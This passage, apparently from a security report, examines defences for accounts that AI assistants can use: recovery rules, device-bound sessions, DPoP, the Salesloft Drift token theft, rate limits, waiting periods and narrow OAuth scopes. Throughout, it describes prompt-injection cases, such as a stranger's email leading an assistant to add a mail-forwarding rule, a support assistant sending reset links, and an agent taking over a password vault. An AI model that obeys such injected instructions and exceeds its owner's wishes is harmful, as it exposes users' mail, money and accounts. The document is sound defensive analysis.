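They allow several ways to show ownership. The owner can save a recovery code in advance, for instance on paper. The service can send a code to an address or phone number it has already confirmed. Someone the owner named beforehand can receive a code and pass it on. For an account with only a password, one of these is enough. For an account with two-factor login, the service must obtain two codes by different methods, or one code together with a login method that still works. If the service checked the owner's identity documents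 when the account was opened, it can check them again instead. It must also notify the owner of every recovery.

The guidelines bind US federal agencies, not companies like Meta, but they are useful for judging what went wrong. Instagram's system sent reset links to addresses it had never confirmed, which breaks the rule for even the weakest accounts. The staff tool that Lucky225 described let one person remove a second factor without proof from the owner, and sent no notification when the address changed.

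An assistant can help with such a procedure as long as ordinary software checks the codes, as the OpenSSH monitor checks passwords. If Ines loses her phone, the provider's assistant could ask for the code she printed when she opened the account and have another sent to a number on file. The printed code has to stay on paper, because if Ines has emailed it to herself, an assistant that reads her mail can find it.

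These rules can also lock out honest users. Most people never show identity documents to open a mailbox or an Instagram account, so the provider has nothing to check them against later. If Ines lost both her phone and her printed code, software that applied the rules strictly would reject her as it would a thief. Platforms introduced support assistants partly to help people in that position, and recovering an Instagram account could already take weeks, according to a security blog that Krebs on Security quoted. To help them faster, a platform could allow recovery after a waiting period, during which it warns the owner at every address and device on record and cancels the recovery if anyone objects. That would protect an owner who still reads messages, but an assistant that can delete mail could remove the warning before the owner sees it.

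## Does binding a session to a device still help?

A service checks the second factor at login, so a thief who copies the session cookie afterwards can use the account without that factor. Session binding is meant to make the copied cookie useless on any other device. It works well against malware that copies the cookie from a user's laptop, but it doesn't stop a misled assistant, which already acts inside the bound session.

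### Stolen sessions for sale

Thieves collect cookies with infostealers, malware that searches a computer for passwords, cookies and keys. Google's *Fighting cookie theft using device bound sessions* points out that the stolen cookies keep working after the owner has removed the malware. Sellers give some of this data away as free samples. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* analyses one that appeared on Telegram on August 2, 2026, and came from 5,871 infected computers. Okta sells login software, including a product that detects stolen sessions.

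| Provider | Session tokens found | Unexpired on August 2 | Share unexpired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 9,829 | 9,213 | 94% |
| Microsoft | 2,491 | 1,763 | 71% |
| Anthropic | 561 | 164 | 29% |
| Amazon | 349 | 254 | 73% |

Okta presents these as tokens for AI providers, but Google, Microsoft and Amazon each use one login for all their services, so most of those three companies' tokens may belong to people who never used an assistant. The Anthropic figure is more specific, and its tokens came from 404 computers, about 7% of the total. Okta also found 2,937 encrypted login tokens, most of them from OpenAI. It judged whether tokens still worked by their expiry dates, but providers may have cancelled some earlier, so the table may overstate how many worked.

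The Hacker News' *Infostealer Logs Expose Replayable AI Tokens That Can Bypass MFA* (2026) describes buyers who want to use a model at the owner's expense. A session with an assistant that can access a mailbox could be worth more, because whoever replays it could ask the assistant to search the mail, without stealing anything from the mail provider.

### A key that stays in the laptop

Malware can read whatever the browser can read, including its cookies. Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026), in *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*, conclude that no software can reliably prevent this on any operating system. Their team at Google therefore developed a protocol, Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC), that makes a copied cookie expire quickly and ties its replacement to a key the thief can't copy. In Ines's mailbox, it would work like this:

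1. Ines logs in with her password and code. The provider's reply asks her browser to set up a bound session.
2. The laptop's security chip creates a pair of keys. The private key stays in the chip, and the browser sends the public key to the provider with a signature made by the private one.
3. The provider stores the public key and returns a short-lived cookie. The cookie lasts ten minutes in the example in W3C's *Device Bound Session Credentials explainer*, a guide from the main standards body for the web.
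4. Until the cookie expires, the browser attaches it to requests as usual.
5. At the first request after that, the browser holds the request back and asks the provider for a new cookie. The provider answers with a challenge, a value for the chip to sign.
6. The chip signs it. The provider checks the signature against the stored public key and sends a new cookie, and the browser releases the request.

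A thief who copied the cookie could use it for up to ten minutes but could not sign the next challenge. In Chrome's studies, half of the signatures took 0.2 seconds or less and 95% took 0.6 seconds or less, so Ines would hardly notice the delay.

Google made DBSC publicly available in Chrome on Windows in spring 2026. In May, it turned DBSC on by default for business and personal Google accounts, according to Google Workspace's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026). Macs followed in August, according to Belfiore's *Sur Mac, Google renforce Chrome contre le vol de cookie de session* (2026). Few other services use it yet. Helme believes his web-security company was among the first outside Google when it began offering DBSC at every login in September (*We rolled out Device Bound Session Credentials to every Report URI login*, 2026). The hosting company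 Vercel was rolling it out in November, according to Zorz's *Vercel ties login sessions to devices, rolls out AI security reviews* (2026).

Ackerman and colleagues report "a significant reduction in session theft" among protected sessions but don't give a figure or say whether thieves moved on to unprotected accounts. The mechanism is a better reason to expect a benefit, because a copied cookie stops working within minutes unless the thief also controls the chip.

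DBSC does not protect every session on a service that offers it. Browsers without DBSC ignore the request in step 1 and use an ordinary cookie. Faulty server code can also leave a session unprotected. Helme's *Everything I learned shipping Device Bound Session Credentials* describes a bug in which the first page after login overwrote the record of the binding. The server then treated the session as one from an older browser and accepted the plain cookie, even though it had logged a successful set-up.

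### Binding a token

Assistants that work through OAuth tokens need a different protocol. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, specify one in which software that presents a token must also prove that it holds a private key. The authorization server ties the token to the matching public key when it issues the token. For each request, the software then creates a new proof:

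$$\text{proof} = \mathrm{Sign}\big(k,\; m,\, u,\, t,\, j,\, H(\text{token})\big)$$

Here $k$ is the private key, $m$ the type of request (such as reading or submitting), $u$ the web address it goes to, $t$ the time, $j$ an identifier for this proof, and $H(\text{token})$ a digest of the token. The service checks the signature and compares the signed details with the request. A thief who has only the token can't create a valid proof. A thief who intercepts a proof can reuse it only briefly and at the same address, or not at all if the service keeps a list of used identifiers.

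If Ines's shop required DPoP, a thief who copied her token from the mail provider's servers could not use it to order anything. But the provider would have to keep the private key in hardware that never releases it, because a thief who found the key and the token in the same database could copy both.

The proof doesn't cover the contents of the request, which Fett and colleagues left out to keep the protocol simple. An order for one box of paper and an order for ten go to the same web address, so their proofs are equally valid. Signing the contents would let the shop detect changes made in transit. It wouldn't let the shop detect a bad order from a misled assistant, because the provider's software would sign whatever order the model wrote.

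An older, cruder method restricts a token to known network addresses. The shop would accept Ines's token only from the provider's servers, without using keys or signatures. A theft in August 2025 provides practical evidence about both methods, although only one was in use.

### The Salesloft Drift breach

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Its maker, Salesloft, held OAuth tokens that let Drift work with its customers' other systems, mainly Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records and support requests. According to an investigation by the security firm Mandiant, summarised in Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, intruders got into Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service that stores source code, between March and June and downloaded material from it. They later entered Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the tokens.

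*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attackers used the tokens to export data from customers' Salesforce accounts from August 8 to at least August 18. On August 9, they also read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts connected to Drift. They then searched the stolen data for passwords and access keys to other systems. Larsen told CyberScoop that more than 700 organizations were potentially affected (*Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*).

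The intruders needed no customer's password or second factor, because a valid token replaces both. They didn't have to mislead the chat agent either.

Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, reported that the intruder first logged in to the company's Salesforce account on August 12, spent several days exploring, and on August 17 exported the text of its support cases in just over three minutes. Cloudflare found 104 access tokens for its own services in that text and replaced them. It found no sign that anyone had misused them.

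### One company that blocked the tokens

Okta was also a Drift customer. According to Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025), someone tried to use its Drift token on its Salesforce account but failed because Okta had already restricted access to listed network addresses. CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks* reports that the same group used the token of another security company, Zscaler, in the same campaign and obtained customers' contact details and the text of some support cases. Zscaler's security chief named limits on network addresses as one of the lessons.

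Okta's explanation rests on a comparison of only two companies, and Okta is describing its own success, but other companies' evidence supports it. Larsen and colleagues published 20 IP addresses that the intruders had used. Eighteen were exit points of Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and the other two belonged to hosting companies. Clari/Salesloft says that genuine Drift traffic comes only from a published list of addresses, and it treats these 20 as malicious. A customer that accepted only the addresses on Drift's list would have refused every request from the 20. One of the 20 belonged to Amazon, which also hosted Drift, so a rule that accepted any Amazon address would have let the intruders in.

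The result is weaker evidence that the rule would stop a determined attacker. Okta's security chief told CyberScoop that the intruders "were not persistent" and had probably run one script against every customer. With hundreds of easier targets, they had little reason to work around Okta's rule. They had also been inside Drift's cloud environment, and requests sent from there might have come from a permitted address.

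A similar theft soon followed at Gainsight, another supplier with access to customers' Salesforce accounts. Okta reports in *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) that it again escaped, and credits a set of controls including address restrictions. Both suppliers had declared their addresses in advance. Many suppliers don't, and some services offer no way to enforce a list of allowed addresses. Okta's security chief estimated that setting up the rules can take days or weeks.

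### An assistant on the right laptop

DBSC does not make the stranger's attack on Ines's mailbox any harder. Suppose the email gets her assistant to add a forwarding rule after her last cookie has expired. The browser holds the request, the provider sends a challenge, the chip signs it, and the provider returns a new cookie and accepts the rule. The signature correctly shows that the request came through Ines's laptop.

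W3C's draft standard, *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2025), excludes a similar case from its goals, that of an attacker active on the user's device. Any program running there as the user can probably have the chip sign things. The draft claims that malware is easier to detect because it has to act locally, but that benefit mostly disappears with an assistant. An attacker who can write to the assistant gets local access without installing anything for a virus scanner to find, and the assistant is supposed to click and type in the browser. Comet's takeover of a 1Password vault, for example, took place entirely inside the user's browser.

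The standard isn't built on WebAuthn, which passkeys use, partly because WebAuthn expects the user to approve each use of a key. A session key has to work in the background, since Ines would not tolerate a fingerprint check every ten minutes. But because the key works without her approval, its use doesn't show that she wanted the forwarding rule.

Binding still has some value here. If the assistant could read a cookie and the stranger got it to send one out, the copy would fail within minutes. The stranger would then have to keep working through the assistant or log in as Ines. Logging in would defeat the binding, because a stranger with Ines's password and second factor would get a session bound to the stranger's own computer. W3C notes that DBSC can assure a website that a session has stayed on the device where it began, but not which device that is.

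### An assistant in a data centre

Many assistants run on a company's servers so that they can work while the user's computer is off. Suppose Ines tries one that operates a browser in a data centre. If the company copies her mailbox cookie there, binding cuts off the assistant's access within ten minutes, just as it would cut off a thief's.

The company could send each challenge back to her laptop for signing. The assistant would then stop whenever the laptop went to sleep. Worse, the chip would confirm that requests came from the laptop when they came from a data centre, so the mail provider could no longer rely on the signature to detect a stolen session.

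Ines could instead log in through the browser in the data centre. If that browser doesn't support DBSC, the provider automatically falls back to an ordinary cookie, as Helme described. Her laptop session stays protected, but the company's servers also hold a second session with the same access to her account, alongside its other customers' sessions. Anyone who steals that session's cookie can use it from any device.

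A better arrangement gives the assistant its own key, stored in hardware in the data centre, and a token bound to that key. The mail provider could then distinguish the assistant's requests from Ines's, give the assistant fewer permissions and cut it off without logging her out. A thief who broke into the data centre could still use the key there. Fett and colleagues warn that an attacker running code inside the client can keep producing proofs while the client is online. But copies of the tokens would be of little use elsewhere, whereas the Drift intruders could use the tokens they stole through Tor.

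Address restrictions also suit this kind of assistant, because a company's servers change address much less often than a person's laptop does. Ines carries her laptop between home, work and cafés, so her mail provider can't list her addresses in advance. Okta could list its staff's addresses only by sending their traffic through a private network. The rule needs care if the assistant can open any web page for any customer, because a thief might get it to send a request with a stolen token from a permitted address.

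For Ines's accounts, the protections compare as follows:

| Event | A key in the device or data centre | A list of permitted addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Malware copies the mailbox cookie from her laptop | Stops the thief when the cookie expires | Impractical, because she moves around |
| Malware stays on her laptop and acts there | No help | No help |
| A thief copies the shop token from the provider's servers | Stops the thief, unless the key was copied too | Stops the thief |
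| A thief works from inside the provider's servers | Helps only after the thief is removed | Helps only after the thief is removed |
| A stranger's email misleads the assistant | No help | No help |

### Short sessions and fast revocation

A service can also limit a stolen credential by letting it expire sooner or by revoking it, which means cancelling it early. How much expiry helps depends on how quickly the thief works. If a credential lasts for a time $T$, the thief takes it at a random point in that time and needs a time $d$ to finish, then the chance that it expires first is

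$$P(\text{interrupted}) = \min\left(1,\ \frac{d}{T}\right)$$

Cloudflare's timeline gives two values for $d$. The export alone took 3 minutes and 22 seconds. The whole intrusion, from the first login to the end of the export, took about four days and 13 hours.

| What the thief has to do | Credential lasts 10 minutes | 1 hour | 1 week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export only | 34% | 5.6% | 0.03% |
| Explore, then export | 100% | 100% | 65% |

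A short lifetime would therefore have stopped the patient intruder at Cloudflare, but probably not a script with preset targets. It helps more when stolen sessions are traded, because days may pass between theft and use. After the breach, Cloudflare began replacing the secrets for services connected to its Salesforce account every week, which corresponds to the last column.

The formula holds only if the thief can't renew the credential, and without binding the thief often can. Okta found that most of the signed tokens in the August sample lasted from a few minutes to an hour, but malware can also steal the refresh tokens that renew them. With DBSC or DPoP, renewal requires the key, which makes short lifetimes more effective.

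Revocation depends on somebody noticing the theft. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's Salesforce tokens on August 20, and Google said the attacks then stopped. This was three days too late for Cloudflare, which learned of the breach only on August 23. Zscaler revoked its token as soon as Salesforce alerted it, a week after the thefts had ended, and its security chief said that by then "it didn't really matter". Okta favours a shared standard that would let services warn each other of a compromise immediately and cancel the affected tokens everywhere. That would shorten the delay after a theft is discovered, but much of the delay in this case came before discovery.

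Zscaler had a better opportunity in July, when it stopped using Drift for unrelated reasons. It left the token active and planned to retire it at the end of August. Cancelling the token in July would have prevented the theft without anyone having to detect an intruder.

Neither measure does much about a misled assistant. It can read the stranger's email and add the forwarding rule within seconds, before even the shortest practical session expires. An assistant that works overnight also needs credentials that last or renew themselves. If Ines notices something odd and ends every session, the assistant can't make another call, but the rule it has already added keeps sending her mail to the stranger. To reverse the suspicious changes when she ends the sessions, the provider would need a record of which session made each change.

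## How much harm fits under a rate limit?

Ending a session or revoking a token helps only once somebody has noticed a problem. A rate limit restricts how much an attacker or a misled assistant can do before then. How well it protects an account depends on what it counts and how much harm one action can do.

### Limits on wrong guesses

Login limits usually count failures. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) set a limit of 100 consecutive failures for a password or code generator, after which the owner has to register it again. NIST also suggests a wait after each failure that gets longer as the count nears the limit, for example from 30 seconds up to an hour. For device PINs, NIST allows only ten wrong entries.

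OWASP's *Anti-automation controls are effective at attacks*, from an older version of its security standard, limits failures to 100 an hour instead. A thief who had Ines's password and guessed six-digit codes at that rate would get 2,400 tries a day and have about a 7% chance of success within a month. NIST's rule would stop the guessing after 100 failures, although the count restarts whenever Ines logs in successfully.

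A misled assistant doesn't trigger limits on failed requests, because the service accepts its requests. Services also cap successful requests, for example to slow programs that copy public profiles in bulk, and only these caps can restrict the assistant.

### An upper bound on the harm

A simple model gives the most harm that such a cap permits:

$$H \le \min(r\,T\,h,\ H_{\text{reach}})$$

Here $r$ is the number of actions allowed per day, $T$ the number of days until somebody notices and stops them, $h$ the most harm one action can do, and $H_{\text{reach}}$ the total harm possible with everything the assistant can reach.

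Suppose a stranger misleads Ines's assistant and Ines stops it after two days. The shop allows ten orders a day of up to $200 each, and her card has $3,000 of credit left. Her mailbox holds 12,000 messages. Suppose also that the provider lets the assistant open 1,000 messages a day and change the recovery address once a day.

| Action | Allowed in two days | Most harm per action | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
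| Read a message | 2,000 | Depends on the message | The 2,000 most damaging messages |
| Pay for an order | 20 | $200 | $3,000, the credit left on the card |
| Change the recovery address | 2 | Control of the mailbox | Control of the mailbox, after one change |

The model works best for payments. The caps alone would allow $4,000 over two days, but the card has less credit than that, so its credit sets the bound. If Ines noticed after one day, she would lose at most $2,000. A spending ceiling of $50 a day would reduce the two-day loss to $100 and still let her buy printer paper. A bound calculated from daily caps is slightly too low if the counter resets at midnight, because a two-day attack can span three calendar days and use three days' allowance.

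The cap keeps five-sixths of the messages from being read but may protect very little of their value. In *Handcrafted Fraud and Extortion*, Benko, Margolis and colleagues (2014) studied Google accounts that criminals had taken over by hand. The hijackers spent an average of three minutes deciding whether an account was worth exploiting, most often by searching the mail, and looked mainly for financial information. An assistant can also search mail, so the first ten messages the stranger reads may be the most valuable ones.

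No cap above zero limits the harm from changing the recovery address, because one change is enough.

### Counting the right thing

Ines's provider caps outgoing mail at 200 messages a day. Benko and colleagues found that hijacked accounts sent only 25% more messages on the suspected day of the hijacking than on the day before, but sent them to 630% more distinct recipients. A cap on new recipients could have caught this change, most of which a cap on messages would have missed.

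The Instagram incident raises the same problem for a whole platform. The 20,225 accounts average about 460 a day, or 19 an hour, over the 44 days before Meta discovered the incident. (The earlier figure of about 450 counts both end dates.) Each account needed only one reset, so a limit of, say, three resets per account per day would never have triggered.

A limit on each requester might not have helped much either. Benko and colleagues found that hijackers in 2012 tried an average of only 9.6 accounts from each network address, perhaps to avoid detection. At that rate, attackers would need about 48 addresses to reset 460 accounts a day.

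Meta has not published the limits on its assistant, so we can only infer which limit would have worked. A limit on the assistant's total resets could have caught the attack only if 460 extra resets a day stood out from its normal volume. If the assistant normally handled 500 resets a day, the attack would have nearly doubled the total. If it handled 20,000, the attack would have added 2.3%, which could look like an ordinary busy day.

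A count of resets sent to addresses new to the account would have been far more sensitive. According to Meta's description, the system should have rejected all such requests, so the normal count was zero. At the average pace, an alarm set at ten a day would have gone off after about half an hour. But the counter would have had to compare the addresses itself, because a count based on the faulty check that let the requests through would have stayed at zero.

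The resets may have started slowly and then sped up, which the average would not show. The average also excludes resets on accounts where a second factor then stopped the attacker. The case for counting new addresses holds either way, because even one reset an hour to a new address would have set off the alarm on the first day.

### Many accounts, each within its limit

*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) simulates how individual limits add up when fifty purchasing agents work for one company. Each agent has its own rate limit and may place orders of up to $50,000. The company can tolerate $250,000 in unrecoverable losses. A price alert then gives all the agents a reason to buy at once.

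Every order passed its individual checks, but the total exceeded the company's tolerance in all 300 runs, averaging 2.4 times that amount. The individual limits were sufficient with ten agents, but with a thousand the total reached 48 times the tolerance. When the software checked a shared running total before each order, every run stayed within the tolerance.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also tested an emergency stop that halts all purchases once observed losses reach the limit. Losses ended at 1.03 times the limit when they were observed without delay, and at 2.2 times the limit with a delay of 50 time steps. This delay is $T$ in the model above. Splitting one large transfer into many small ones got the full $1.5 million past the individual caps, but only $459,000 past the shared total.

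For a mail provider, the equivalent of the price alert is a malicious message that reaches many customers' assistants. Each assistant might add only one forwarding rule, so the provider would have to count rules across all customers to see that thousands pointed to the same outside address.

The shared total has two drawbacks. In the simulation, it allowed only 14% of the purchases in the rush, some of which the company might have wanted. It also depends on setting correctly how much each action counts toward the total, which Mohammadi and Bindschaedler call the central open problem. For a purchase, a provider can start from the price, but it would struggle to choose a figure for a leaked email.

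### Waiting periods

A single change of recovery address can be enough to take over an account, so some platforms delay such changes. Google's *Set up recovery options* describes a wait of up to a week. Microsoft waits 30 days to replace all of an account's contact details (*What does “Security info change is still pending” mean?*) or to remove a single sign-in method (*What does "Scheduled for removal" mean?*). Apple's *About Stolen Device Protection for iPhone* describes a much shorter delay.

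| Platform and change | Wait | What the owner can do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Google, new recovery phone number | Up to 7 days | Possibly still receive codes through the old details |
| Microsoft, all contact details replaced | 30 days | Receive warnings at the old details and report the change |
| Microsoft, one sign-in method removed | 30 days | Keep using the method and cancel its removal |
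| Apple, account password changed on an iPhone away from familiar places | 1 hour, then a second face or fingerprint check | Mark the phone as lost |

In the model, a change that takes effect after a wait $W$ gives the stranger nothing if Ines cancels it first ($T < W$). The study of hijacked Google accounts gives a rough idea of how often that would happen. Of 5,000 accounts that Google returned to their owners in November 2012, 22% were back within an hour and half within 13 hours. The owners must have noticed the problem before they got their accounts back, so at least 22% of them would have noticed it during a one-hour wait.

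These figures leave out people who never got their accounts back. Hijackers also often changed the password, so owners noticed when they couldn't log in. If an assistant replaced only the recovery address, Ines could still log in and would depend on the provider's notice to learn of the change.

NIST requires services to support at least two notification addresses per account and to send every notice to all of them, with some exceptions for postal addresses. This protects Ines only if one of the addresses doesn't deliver to the mailbox, such as her phone number, because the assistant can read and perhaps delete anything in the mailbox.

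A notice can also include a way around the wait. In *How to cancel an unauthorized ‘security info replacement’?* (2024), a user of Microsoft's support forum quotes a warning received 16 days before a stranger's address was due to replace the user's own. The warning gave the new address and the date, which an owner needs to know, but it also had a button to skip the wait by using the existing security details. If the only such detail is an email address whose mailbox the assistant can open, a misled assistant might be able to approve the change itself.

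Apple added the delay in response to thieves who watch someone enter a passcode and then steal the phone. MacRumors' *iOS 26.4 Enables Stolen Device Protection by Default for All iPhones* (2026) reports that Apple turned the protection on by default for all iPhone users. But the delay normally doesn't apply at home or at work, where a malicious email can mislead an assistant just as easily. Owners can choose to apply it everywhere.

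Microsoft's 30-day wait limits account takeover more than it limits misuse. During the wait, a person without two-factor authentication can't change the password but can still use Outlook.com and buy from Microsoft's store. An assistant with the same access could keep reading mail and spending money. Microsoft also bars its support agents from sending reset links or changing account details, which is effectively a limit of zero on the action that Instagram's assistant performed 460 times a day.

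There is little evidence of how many takeovers these waits prevent. Apple has not indicated how common the crime was, according to Six Colors (2026). The games company Valve said in December 2015 that criminals were hijacking 77,000 accounts a month on Steam, its online store, and stealing the owners' virtual items. It had begun holding trades for three days, and extended the hold to 15 days in March 2016, according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Valve Tighten Steam Trading Security Again*. Valve called the holds "helpful" but gave no figure for their effect.

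### Undoing the damage

An undo window lets an action take effect immediately and gives the owner time to reverse it. PC Gamer describes one that Steam introduced for trades of certain items. A user can reverse the last seven days of trades, which returns the items to their previous owners. Steam then bars the user from trading for 30 days.

The best-measured effect comes from Google. In October 2011, hijackers who changed an account's password also mass-deleted the victim's mail in 46% of cases. Google then began letting owners who recovered their accounts restore deleted mail and undo changes to settings. By November 2012, the deletion rate had fallen to 1.6%, and the share of hijackers who changed recovery options had dropped from 60% to 21%. Benko and colleagues credit the new restore option for the fall in deletions, since deleting mail no longer achieved much. But other defences were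 changing too, and these figures don't measure how many accounts hijackers entered.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for fully reversing an assistant's action. The system must have a complete record of the earlier state, the person or program undoing the action must be able to restore that state, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. Adding a forwarding rule can meet all three if Ines removes the rule before any mail arrives. Once a message has been forwarded, deleting the rule protects only later mail.

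The paper gives draft ratings to 536 tools that assistants can use through a common connection standard, and puts 115 of them (21%) in the irreversible class. When one author reviewed 148 of the ratings with an AI's help, 67 went up and only six went down, so the draft may understate the problem.

Restoring an old state can also destroy newer work. In Waghmare and Sufi's file tests, restoring a complete earlier copy erased changes that someone else had made since. If Ines's provider reset all her settings to Monday's version, she would lose the legitimate rule she added on Tuesday. The provider would do better to reverse only the assistant's changes and ask her about any that overlap with her own.

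Steam can return a traded item because it controls both accounts, but Ines's mail provider doesn't control the stranger's computer. Any rate limit that lets her send mail at all would also let the assistant send the stranger one message containing a tax return or a confidential quote. Refunding her or restoring her settings later would not make that information secret again.

### The cost to honest users

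An attacker can use a lockout to keep out the account's owner. Anyone who knows Ines's username could enter wrong passwords until the service disabled her login. CSF Tools' *Unsuccessful Logon Attempts*, which reproduces a NIST rule for protecting sensitive government information, says that automatic lockouts are mostly temporary for this reason. A cap on a support assistant's total resets has the same weakness on a larger scale. If the assistant refused every request after the first 1,000 each day, an attacker could use up the allowance with dummy accounts and leave real owners without help. Slowing down requests and alerting staff would be safer than refusing everyone.

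Waiting periods also delay owners who are repairing the damage. Balaji VG (2026) complained on Microsoft's forum that the delay, which is meant to give owners time to object, meant waiting a month to remove a hacker's address from a recovered account. Another user reported losing access to important services after an ordinary update of contact details (Azab, 2026, *Account locked due to 30-day security info update*). Microsoft's rules are hardest on people who use two-factor authentication, who lose access to the whole account for the 30 days unless they can cancel the change.

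Some platforms shorten the wait for owners who can give stronger proof. Google may accept a new recovery phone number sooner from someone with a trusted passkey or security key, and Valve exempted users of its authenticator app from the trade holds. If Ines had a trusted passkey that her assistant could not use without her, she could replace a lost phone number quickly, while a stranger working through the assistant would still have to wait.

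## Are permission limits narrow enough?

A rate limit slows a misled assistant down but doesn't change what it can do. Permission scoping can take away some of its powers. Engineers can restrict the tools the assistant has, the data its credentials can access, and the values it can pass in each call.

| Level | Question for Ines's mail provider | A narrow answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Can the assistant send mail at all? | Only during a task that needs it |
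| Data | Which messages can it read? | Only receipts from the shop |
| Values | May this text go to this address? | Only if Ines has approved the address |

Limits on tools and data are common, but they often allow more than the assistant's features need. Limits on values are much rarer.

### What an OAuth scope leaves open

An OAuth scope usually names a kind of action. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, give the example of a user who wants an assistant to transfer $100 to Bob. The bank can only ask whether the assistant may make transfers. If the user agrees, the bank still doesn't know the amount, the recipient, or that the user wanted only one transfer. Ines's shop token has the same gap because it covers orders, so a box of printer paper and a $200 pair of headphones need the same permission.

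The bank could offer a narrower scope, such as transfers of up to $500. That would reduce the worst loss, but if Ines asked the assistant to pay $100, it could still pay $499. If each scope also specified the payee, the list would become unmanageable, because 20 spending limits and 1,000 possible payees would require 20,000 scopes.

*RFC 9396* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell) specifies an extension to OAuth called rich authorization requests. The software sends a structured description of the action it is requesting, instead of naming a scope. In the RFC's example, the description contains a payment of €123.50, the name "Merchant A" and the merchant's account number. The authorization server shows the details to the owner, and the payment service enforces them. Ines's shop could use the extension to issue a token for one box of paper.

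The extension works best when somebody knows the values in advance. "Pay a quarter of my Citi balance from my Chase account" has no fixed amount until Citi reports the balance. A task with five payments would also need five approvals, or one approval that listed them all. Because each service defines its own fields, Lodderstedt and colleagues could not offer a standard way to tell whether one request asks for more than another. For example, permission to write may include permission to read at one service but not at another.

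Sharma and colleagues built a system called PAuth that handles the Citi example as follows:

1. The user submits the task, and each bank receives its text.
2. A language model at Chase translates the task into the call that Chase should expect: a transfer to Citi of the Citi balance divided by four.
3. Citi reports a balance of $400 and signs the answer, so the assistant can't alter it.
4. Chase checks the signature and does the division. It accepts a payment of $100 to Citi but not one of $101, or one to anybody else.
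5. If the assistant proposes any other call, Chase asks the user.

In tests, PAuth accepted all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 bad calls. The researchers assumed that the user's request was unambiguous and that the services' models would translate it correctly. Ines's request to reorder printer paper would be harder, because the item number comes from an email. Her mail provider could sign a statement that the email was in her mailbox, but the email could still be a fake receipt from a stranger.

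### How much access assistants get in practice

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) compared the permissions that ChatGPT and Claude requested for connecting to other services with the permissions their features needed. Six of the nine connections examined requested more access than their features needed. The table counts methods, the individual operations that a service offers to outside software.

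| Connection | Methods allowed by the requested permissions | Methods allowed by the narrowest sufficient permissions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT to Gmail | 50 | 32 |
| ChatGPT to Google Calendar | 12 | 5 |
| ChatGPT to Notion | 32 | 13 |
| ChatGPT to Dropbox | 44 | 25 |
| Claude to Google Drive | 45 | 27 |
| Claude to Notion | 32 | 29 |

ChatGPT advertised only the ability to read Gmail and Google Calendar, but its permissions also covered changing and deleting emails and events. The companies may have narrowed these permissions since. A stranger can't easily use an email to exploit a permission if the assistant has no tool for it, but a thief who copies the token can use the permission without the assistant's tools.

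In the Drift theft, the intruders used the chat agent's tokens to query customers' Salesforce records for support cases, accounts, users and sales opportunities, according to Larsen and colleagues. Larsen and colleagues did not list the tokens' scopes. An agent that talks to potential customers plausibly needs sales contacts, but its need for the full text of old support cases, where Cloudflare found its exposed access tokens, is less clear. One limit did hold, since the stolen email tokens opened only the accounts that people had connected to Drift, and no others at the same companies.

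A broader grant contributed to a break-in at Vercel, the hosting company. According to Context AI's *Security Update* (2026), at least one Vercel employee had used a work account to sign up for Context AI's office software and had chosen "Allow All". The software let AI agents act in a user's other applications. An intruder entered Context AI's cloud systems, probably stole some users' tokens, and appears to have used one to get into Vercel's Google Workspace. Vercel itself was not a Context AI customer. Context AI pointed out that Vercel's settings had apparently let an employee grant such broad access. The criticism is fair, though Context AI has an interest in sharing the blame.

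Larger surveys suggest these are not isolated cases. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 skills, which are packages of instructions and code that people add to an agent. It found that 6,590 of them (9.6%) could do more than the user's task required. The paper's detector makes some mistakes, so the count is approximate.

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined a more basic problem, servers that don't require a login. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a common standard for connecting assistants to outside tools. Of 7,973 live MCP servers on the internet, 40.55% offered their tools to anyone. Most of the open servers that the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data, so the percentage overstates the danger to real accounts.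 But one gave access to more than 5,000 records from a company's customer database.

Zhou and colleagues also found at least one flaw in every OAuth login they tested. They could test only 119 of the 2,428 servers that used OAuth, and the others may differ. Many of the flaws could let an outsider take over an account. Narrow scopes would then limit the damage only to the permissions the owner had already granted.

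### Choosing the smallest set of permissions

Working out which permissions a task needs is harder than it looks because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, more than one scope permits 24 of the 37 methods. The MiniScope system that Zhu and colleagues built starts with no permissions and takes a plan from the assistant, such as "list messages, then open one". It looks up which scopes permit each step and solves a small optimization problem:

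$$\min_x \sum_v \mathrm{cost}(v)\,x_v \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_{v \in A_i} x_v \ge 1 \ \text{ for every step } i$$

Here $x_v$ is 1 if MiniScope requests scope $v$ and 0 if it doesn't, $\mathrm{cost}(v)$ is the number of methods that the scope allows, and $A_i$ is the set of scopes that permit step $i$. Suppose a task involves reading events and adding one. A "read events" scope allows four methods, an "edit events" scope allows nine, including reading, and a "manage calendar" scope allows all 37. "Edit events" alone covers both steps with the lowest total, nine methods, so MiniScope asks the user for that scope. It then checks every call against the permissions the user has granted, and it never gives the assistant the real credentials.

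MiniScope made tasks take 1–6% longer. Zhu and colleagues also asked language models to choose the scopes. GPT-5's choices allowed up to 12% more methods on average than necessary, and the choices of Qwen3-30B, a smaller open model, allowed up to 119% more. Current models would probably do better, but an ordinary program already finds the narrowest sufficient set exactly.

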